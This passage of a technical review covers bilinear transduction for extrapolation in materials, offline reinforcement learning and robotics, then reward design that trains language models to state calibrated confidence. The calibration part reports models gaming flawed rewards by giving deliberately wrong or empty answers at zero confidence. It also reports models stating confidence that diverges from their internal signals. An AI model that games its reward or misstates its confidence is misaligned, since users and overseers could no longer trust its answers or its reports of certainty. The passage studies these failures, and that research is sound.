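| Hydration energy, FreeSolv | 643 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

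In four of the ten wins on solids, the margin is no larger than the method's standard error. For AFLOW, Segal and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the one with the lowest error on the held-out materials. This favours their method, although they found that the settings made little difference. The method still lost narrowly on band gap and thermal expansion.

The precision comes from a ranking task. The test set mixes the held-out materials with an equal number of ordinary ones, and the model selects the 30% with the highest predictions. The precision is the share of these in the true top 30%, but each ordinary material selected by mistake counts 19 times, because ordinary materials are 19 times as common in the full data. For the bulk modulus in the Materials Project, the model selects about 190 materials. If all of them were held-out materials chosen at random, the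 precision would be 0.60. Replacing 16 of them with ordinary materials would lower it to about 0.22. The large gap in precision could therefore come from a small number of mistakes, though these mistakes would be serious in a real search.

The yield-strength result is the least reliable. Only about 16 of the 312 steels are held out, and the model selects nine or ten. Two more or two fewer correct selections would change the precision by about 0.2.

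Segal and colleagues also report what share of the held-out samples each model correctly identifies as lying beyond the training range. For solids, bilinear transduction identifies 18% on average and the best baseline 6%, but on nine of the twelve properties bilinear transduction identifies fewer than one in five. For molecules, it identifies 28%, against 11% for Chemprop, a network that takes the molecular graph as input. This lead comes entirely from FreeSolv, which has about 32 held-out molecules. On the other three datasets, Chemprop is slightly ahead, with 13% against 11%.

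### Does the model just learn to predict upwards?

The original method pairs every training sample with every other, but Segal and colleagues pair a target with a reference only if the reference has a lower value, so the model learns only upward steps. Samples with higher values therefore serve as targets more often. With four samples of values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the highest is a target three times and the lowest never. In a large dataset, half of all pairs have a target in the top 29% of values. A model could become better at predicting high values just by seeing them more often, without learning anything from analogies.

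The model may also predict too high a value at inference. The value of a new material is not known in advance, so its reference may have a higher value, and the model has never trained on pairs where the reference was higher.

If the model is biased upwards, it should do worse on ordinary materials. On the validation data, bilinear transduction had larger errors than CrabNet on all twelve solid properties, including 19.4 GPa against 10.2 for the bulk modulus in the Materials Project and 0.61 eV against 0.35 for the AFLOW band gap. But CrabNet also represents the elements differently, which could explain some of the difference. Ridge regression uses the same descriptors as bilinear transduction on AFLOW and the Materials Project, and bilinear transduction did at least as well as ridge regression on eight of the nine properties in those datasets. These are also absolute errors, so they don't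 show whether the predictions were too high.

The simplest form of this shortcut, adding the same amount to every prediction, would detect more extreme materials but leave the ranking unchanged. Bilinear transduction had the best precision on nine of the twelve solid properties, so a constant shift can't be the whole explanation, but the extra weight on high values still could be. One could test this by giving a baseline the same weights, or by training bilinear transduction on pairs in both directions.

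### A simpler way to extrapolate in value

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, test extrapolation in structure and in value on the same dataset. It contains 9,024 layered compounds, each made of a host structure with atoms of another element between its layers. Their method takes features from three graph networks pretrained on other data, freezes them, and trains only a simple regression model on top. They compare it with one graph network fine-tuned from end to end. The errors in formation energy, in eV per atom, were:

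| Test materials | Fine-tuned network | Frozen features, simple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| New host structures | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.378 | 0.205 |
| New structures and energies | 0.308 | 0.199 |

New values were harder to predict than new structures for both methods, and the frozen features helped most with new values. Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that end-to-end training ties a network's features to the values in its training data, while a simple regression model continues the trend beyond them. Part of the gain may come from using three networks instead of one. Their method made systematic errors on graphite compounds, whose electronic structure differs sharply from that of the other materials, and on a host containing yttrium, an element with few training examples.

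Nobody appears to have compared this approach with bilinear transduction on the same materials. For molecules, *BOOM* (Hiszpanski, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) now provides a suitable benchmark, which also selects its test molecules by property value. It tests more than 150 combinations of model and task and confirms that current models perform poorly outside the training distribution.

### Finding familiar references in offline reinforcement learning

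An agent trained on recorded data can drift into unfamiliar states, where its networks are unreliable. Most methods reduce this risk by keeping the agent's actions close to the recorded ones or by penalising uncertain outcomes. *Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim) instead splits each state into a reference and a residual, with the aim of keeping both familiar.

They simulate the reference state instead of picking it from the recordings. They train a model to predict the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. Starting from recorded states, they use this model to step backwards in time with random actions that lead away from the data. Followed forwards, these paths lead back to the data, and a small policy learns to follow them. When the agent meets a new state, they simulate one step of this policy towards the data (three steps in a few tasks) and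 use the resulting state as the reference.

This is more modest extrapolation than in the original experiments, where a residual could be as long as the whole training range. If the agent is far outside the recorded states, a reference one step away will be outside them too. The networks also have extra layers after the inner product, so they lack the bilinear form that the original guarantee requires.

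Song and colleagues added their method to four existing algorithms and tested it on D4RL, a benchmark with three simulated robots that run, hop or walk. The normalised scores, averaged over tasks, were:

| Base algorithm | Alone | With reference-seeking | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 61.6 | 64.0 | 10 of 12 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 77.3 | 3 of 9 |
| MOPO | 67.2 | 70.1 | 7 of 12 |
| MOBILE | 70.6 | 74.8 | 9 of 12 |

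The average gains are small, and results on individual tasks vary a lot. Adding the method to MOPO lowered the hopping robot's score from 62.8 to 39.5 on one dataset and raised it from 74.9 to 101.4 on another. Song and colleagues also tuned two settings for each task when they added their method to MOPO and MOBILE, but used published settings for the originals. The comparison with CQL is fairer because CQL's main setting stayed the same.

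In an ablation with CQL, the average score fell to 48.4, well below CQL alone, when the references came from a direct search similar to the original one. Splitting the state can therefore lower performance if the references are poor. However, that search considered only 30 candidates to save computation, so it may have missed much better ones.

On NeoRL, a benchmark with more cautiously collected recordings, MOPO's average score rose from 28.5 to 44.4. One task, on which MOPO by itself had almost completely failed, accounts for over 40% of this gain. All of these tests use simulated robots with continuous states, and none uses camera images. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for the improvement need further study.

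### Robots and language models in 2026

In *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the current state as the reference and the change needed to reach a goal as the residual. They describe this change by comparing how long it takes to reach the goal from other states with how long it takes to reach the current state from them. The description should be the same for opening a drawer whether a nearby window is open or closed.

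On eight simulated manipulation tasks, their method succeeded 56.3% of the time on average, while a method with the same residuals but no inner product succeeded 39.6% of the time. They then removed all direct examples of certain combinations from the training data, such as opening the drawer while the window was closed but unlocked. The agent could still open the drawer by a detour, so they counted direct solutions separately. In that environment, their method solved the missing combinations directly in 73% of attempts, against 51% for the best alternative. The gains depend on the task. When the robot had to move two cubes, a simpler method succeeded 60% of the time and theirs 50%.

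*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extends bilinear transduction to robots that work from camera images. It takes residuals between the features of a frozen, pretrained vision network, and trains a second model to choose the references. The inner product guides a process that gradually turns random noise into an action, rather than predicting the action directly. This lets the robot learn several good ways to do a task instead of averaging them. Averaging fails when, for example, some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, because the average path hits the obstacle.

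For goals outside the range of the demonstrations, the success rates were:

| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flow model | 30% | 18% |
| Bilinear transduction | 58% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 79% | 50% |

Plain bilinear transduction already did far better than the standard model, which supports the original idea in a harder setting, though the evidence isn't fully independent because Abhishek Gupta is an author of both papers. The choice of references again mattered. In an ablation, replacing the learned choice with references from the same time step lowered success from 81% to 67%.

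Jung and colleagues also found that errors tended to be larger when the residual was unlike those in training. This provides a warning signal that doesn't require comparing predictions from several references. They measured the errors against recorded expert actions, so it is less clear how well the signal predicts whether a robot will complete its task.

Ousherovitch and Wang applied their version of transduction to language models. In one test, a model had to infer an unfamiliar text transformation from a few examples, such as interleaving a word with its reverse and then deleting the vowels. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 19.8% accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning with a vote over 16 answers reached 30.2%. Their method searches for two familiar transformations that together explain the examples and shows the model how each one works. It reached 45.3%, or 76.0% when the researchers supplied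 the correct pair. The method has no inner product, so the gain comes from finding and combining familiar parts. It needs training data that specify how the transformations are related, which ordinary text rarely provides.

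## Rewarding language models for stating accurate confidence

A language model can write its confidence next to its answer, as in "Canberra, 90%". The model generates this number as text, unlike a softmax probability, and training makes it accurate only if something scores it. In reinforcement learning, the reward can score the stated confidence, and several recent methods base this reward on a proper scoring rule.

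### Why right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence

In the usual training of reasoning models, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model gave it 99% or 10% confidence. Training also favors guessing over saying "I don't know", because a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" gets 0. Most benchmarks have the same flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

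*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, after training it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Despite this apparent improvement in calibration, the model must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, because 0.37 is also the share of wrong answers. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). On six unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

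*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4% and ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372, but AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

The training algorithm can also contribute to overconfidence. Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models overconfident when they predict chance outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. Removing the division fixed the overconfidence, and two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, didn't cause it.

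For example, suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the model's sampled predictions all lie close to 0.8. Under the Brier score, increasing a prediction by 0.01 raises the reward by about 0.004 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.016 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel, and the prediction stays where it is. But the rewards are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the two changes equal in size. Since the event happens more often than not, the predictions then drift towards 1.

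### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

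$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Misstating the confidence lowers the expected reward by the square of the gap between $q$ and $p$, so the best report is $q = p$. An honest report has an expected reward of $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing its most likely answer. If one candidate answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct and another has 0.3, honest reports give expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming 0.9 for the better answer lowers its expected reward to 0.27.

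*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards of this kind are equivalent to exams that penalize wrong answers. In each exam, a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. If $t$ is random with density $2(1-t)$, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$, its average score is exactly the RLCR reward. A model that overstates its confidence answers in some exams where a blank would have a higher expected score.

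The Brier term also changes how much the model learns from each question. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer receives $2q$ more reward than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, whereas it is always 1 with the right-or-wrong reward. The model may therefore learn less from hard questions with RLCR, because a well-calibrated model states low confidence on them.

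### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If the reward consists only of the Brier term, a model earns the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, while an answer with an honest 50% confidence earns −0.25. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in zero accuracy and a perfect ECE.

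Adding a correctness reward doesn't always remove this incentive. With the log score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer earns

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 the model would get for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Trying to answer is better only when $p$ is above about 0.65. Doubling the Brier term has a similar effect, because the expected reward for an honest answer is then $p(2p-1)$, which is negative below 0.5.

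Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. If $S(p, c)$ is the penalty for reporting $p$ when the outcome is $c$, and a right answer earns a bonus of $\lambda$, then the honest reward never falls as $p$ rises if and only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } p$$

For the Brier score the left side is $1 - 2p$, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score it is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

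They tested this on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past draws and predicted the next, or could answer −1 to abstain. When trained with the log score, it abstained with zero confidence nearly every time. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score did not have this problem and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score.

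Tan and colleagues found much more of this behaviour in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their modified HotpotQA leaves out some paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the facts needed to answer them. The accuracies were:

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
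| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |

On HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. The theory doesn't explain why the same reward led to total collapse on DeepMath but did almost no harm on Big-Math.

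Sound incentives don't guarantee good training either. Another reward in the study meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions, yet the model trained with it reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath questions. Conversely, shrinking the log term to about a fifth kept accuracy close to that of the correctness-only reward, although giving up can still, in theory, yield more reward than trying when the chance of being right is below 0.5%.

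### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. A separate run used 15,000 mathematics problems. The strongest competitor was a second seven-billion-parameter model, trained to predict from the question and the written solution whether the answer was right. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC:

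| Training | Trained task | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong, separate predictor | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% / 0.39 / 0.56 | 47.8% / 0.45 / 0.53 |
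| Mathematics: right-or-wrong | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong, separate predictor | 72.9% / 0.10 / 0.78 | 52.5% / 0.33 / 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |

RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy on the trained tasks. Its ECE was much lower than that of right-or-wrong training, but a model that always stated 63% on HotpotQA would also have an ECE near zero, so AUROC is better evidence. The separate predictor ranked the mathematics answers better than RLCR did, but it did worse on unfamiliar tasks and requires a second large model.

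The probability that the right-or-wrong model gave to the words of its answer took even less computation to obtain. On HotpotQA it had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues don't report how these probabilities perform after a correction like temperature scaling, which would probably remove most of the ECE gap on HotpotQA. It would not close the gap on unfamiliar tasks or in mathematics, where the probabilities had AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.52 respectively.

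Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

How much RLCR improves calibration depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 for right-or-wrong training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. Even for the model with the best HotpotQA result, stated confidence is about 21 points off on unfamiliar tasks.

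Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the mathematics model on 500 example analyses before RLCR. This improved its calibration but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Training only the stated number

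*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses the log score without a correctness reward and still avoids the collapse. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and changes only how the model states its confidence. The model can't raise its reward by deliberately answering wrongly, because the reward never affects the answer.

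Rewarding Doubt trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82). The probe also had the lower ECE on each of four other models, while Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three of them.

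Transfer to new tasks was uneven. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions it stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach on HotpotQA, with a Brier reward that affected only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suspect that earlier training with a right-or-wrong reward had made the model a poor starting point.

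### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, while calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the confidence. DCPO scored 41.6% on the AIME, and across five benchmarks it averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

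This is weaker evidence against RLCR than it seems. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so seven points is about two problems. The RLCR model also had to state its confidence, not just answer. When the model with right-or-wrong training had to do the same, its score across the five benchmarks fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. Under the same conditions, then, the loss from RLCR is about one point. The loss was larger on one set of programming problems, from 32.0% to 26.7%.

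Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no loss at all. They trained the same base model with each method and tested it on eight mathematics and eight general benchmarks:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | General: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 64.2% / 0.315 / 0.73 | 43.9% / 0.515 / 0.64 |
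| RLCR | 65.3% / 0.145 / 0.82 | 44.0% / 0.312 / 0.69 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% / 0.169 / 0.81 | 43.7% / 0.240 / 0.70 |
| DCPO | 64.7% / 0.122 / 0.78 | 44.0% / 0.324 / 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.086 / 0.86 | 45.7% / 0.182 / 0.71 |

DCPO has no advantage in accuracy here. Its calibration reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper score. The target is a weighted average of the success rate across all answers to the question and the correctness of the particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With equal weights and six of eight answers right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right should state 0.75, but its average reward is higher if it states 0.875.

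CalibSFT, the addition that did best, addresses a different weakness, which is that models rarely state low confidence. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the responses from three models had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, and it changes the probability of each number in proportion to how often the model writes it. If a model writes "50%" once in a thousand answers, that number hardly becomes more likely, even where its reward would be much higher than that for "95%". After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

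Wang and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on its own answers, after replacing the confidence stated in each one. The new confidence is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts and the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The fine-tuning data contain the same number of examples for each confidence value, and the model learns the reasoning only from right answers.

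The models trained in these experiments had at most about nine billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models, but lacked the computing power to test this.

### Long answers and agents

A single confidence score is not very informative for a long answer that mixes true and false statements. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give each sentence a confidence score, and compares each score with a separate fact check. The model should give false sentences low scores so that readers can spot them, but the reward doesn't penalise a sentence merely for being false.

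For agents, which act over many steps, confidence is often most useful as a prediction of whether the whole task will succeed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search make agents overconfident because search results are noisy, and proposes a joint reward for accuracy and calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) scores the confidence at every step against the final outcome. This method raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, using recorded attempts by a Qwen2.5-7B agent in two text-game environments and a simulated web shop. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, so it had mainly learned to judge task difficulty.

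### Self-assessment or a manner of speaking?

A scoring rule rewards stated confidence that matches results, regardless of how the model produces the number. The model might use an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, or it might learn to state "60%" for a certain type of question.

There is good evidence that models form an internal estimate of their confidence even without calibration rewards. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3 27B and found information about confidence at the position just after the answer, before the model had read the request to state its confidence. Copying the activations at that position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. These activations also explained variation in stated confidence that the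 token probabilities did not.

A model's stated confidence can still misrepresent its internal signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their internal signals are more informative. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in Qwen2.5-7B the internal direction that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence, so a change along one hardly affects the other.

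A model's stated confidence can also depend on whether it uses words or numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that when a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% in numbers.

Sometimes a forecasting model's stated confidence ranks outcomes about as well as a probe of its activations does, but is less well calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the two had almost identical AUROCs (0.758 and 0.756), but the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093 and the probe 0.044. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. Post-hoc calibration could probably fix most of this miscalibration.

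The evidence for models trained with RLCR is indirect. Damani and colleagues had their model write 16 analyses of the same solution, and its stated confidence usually changed little. Confidence varied more between different solutions to the same question, so the model wasn't simply assigning one number per question. They also summed its confidence in mutually exclusive answers, which should total at most 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model could be highly confident in two contradictory answers.
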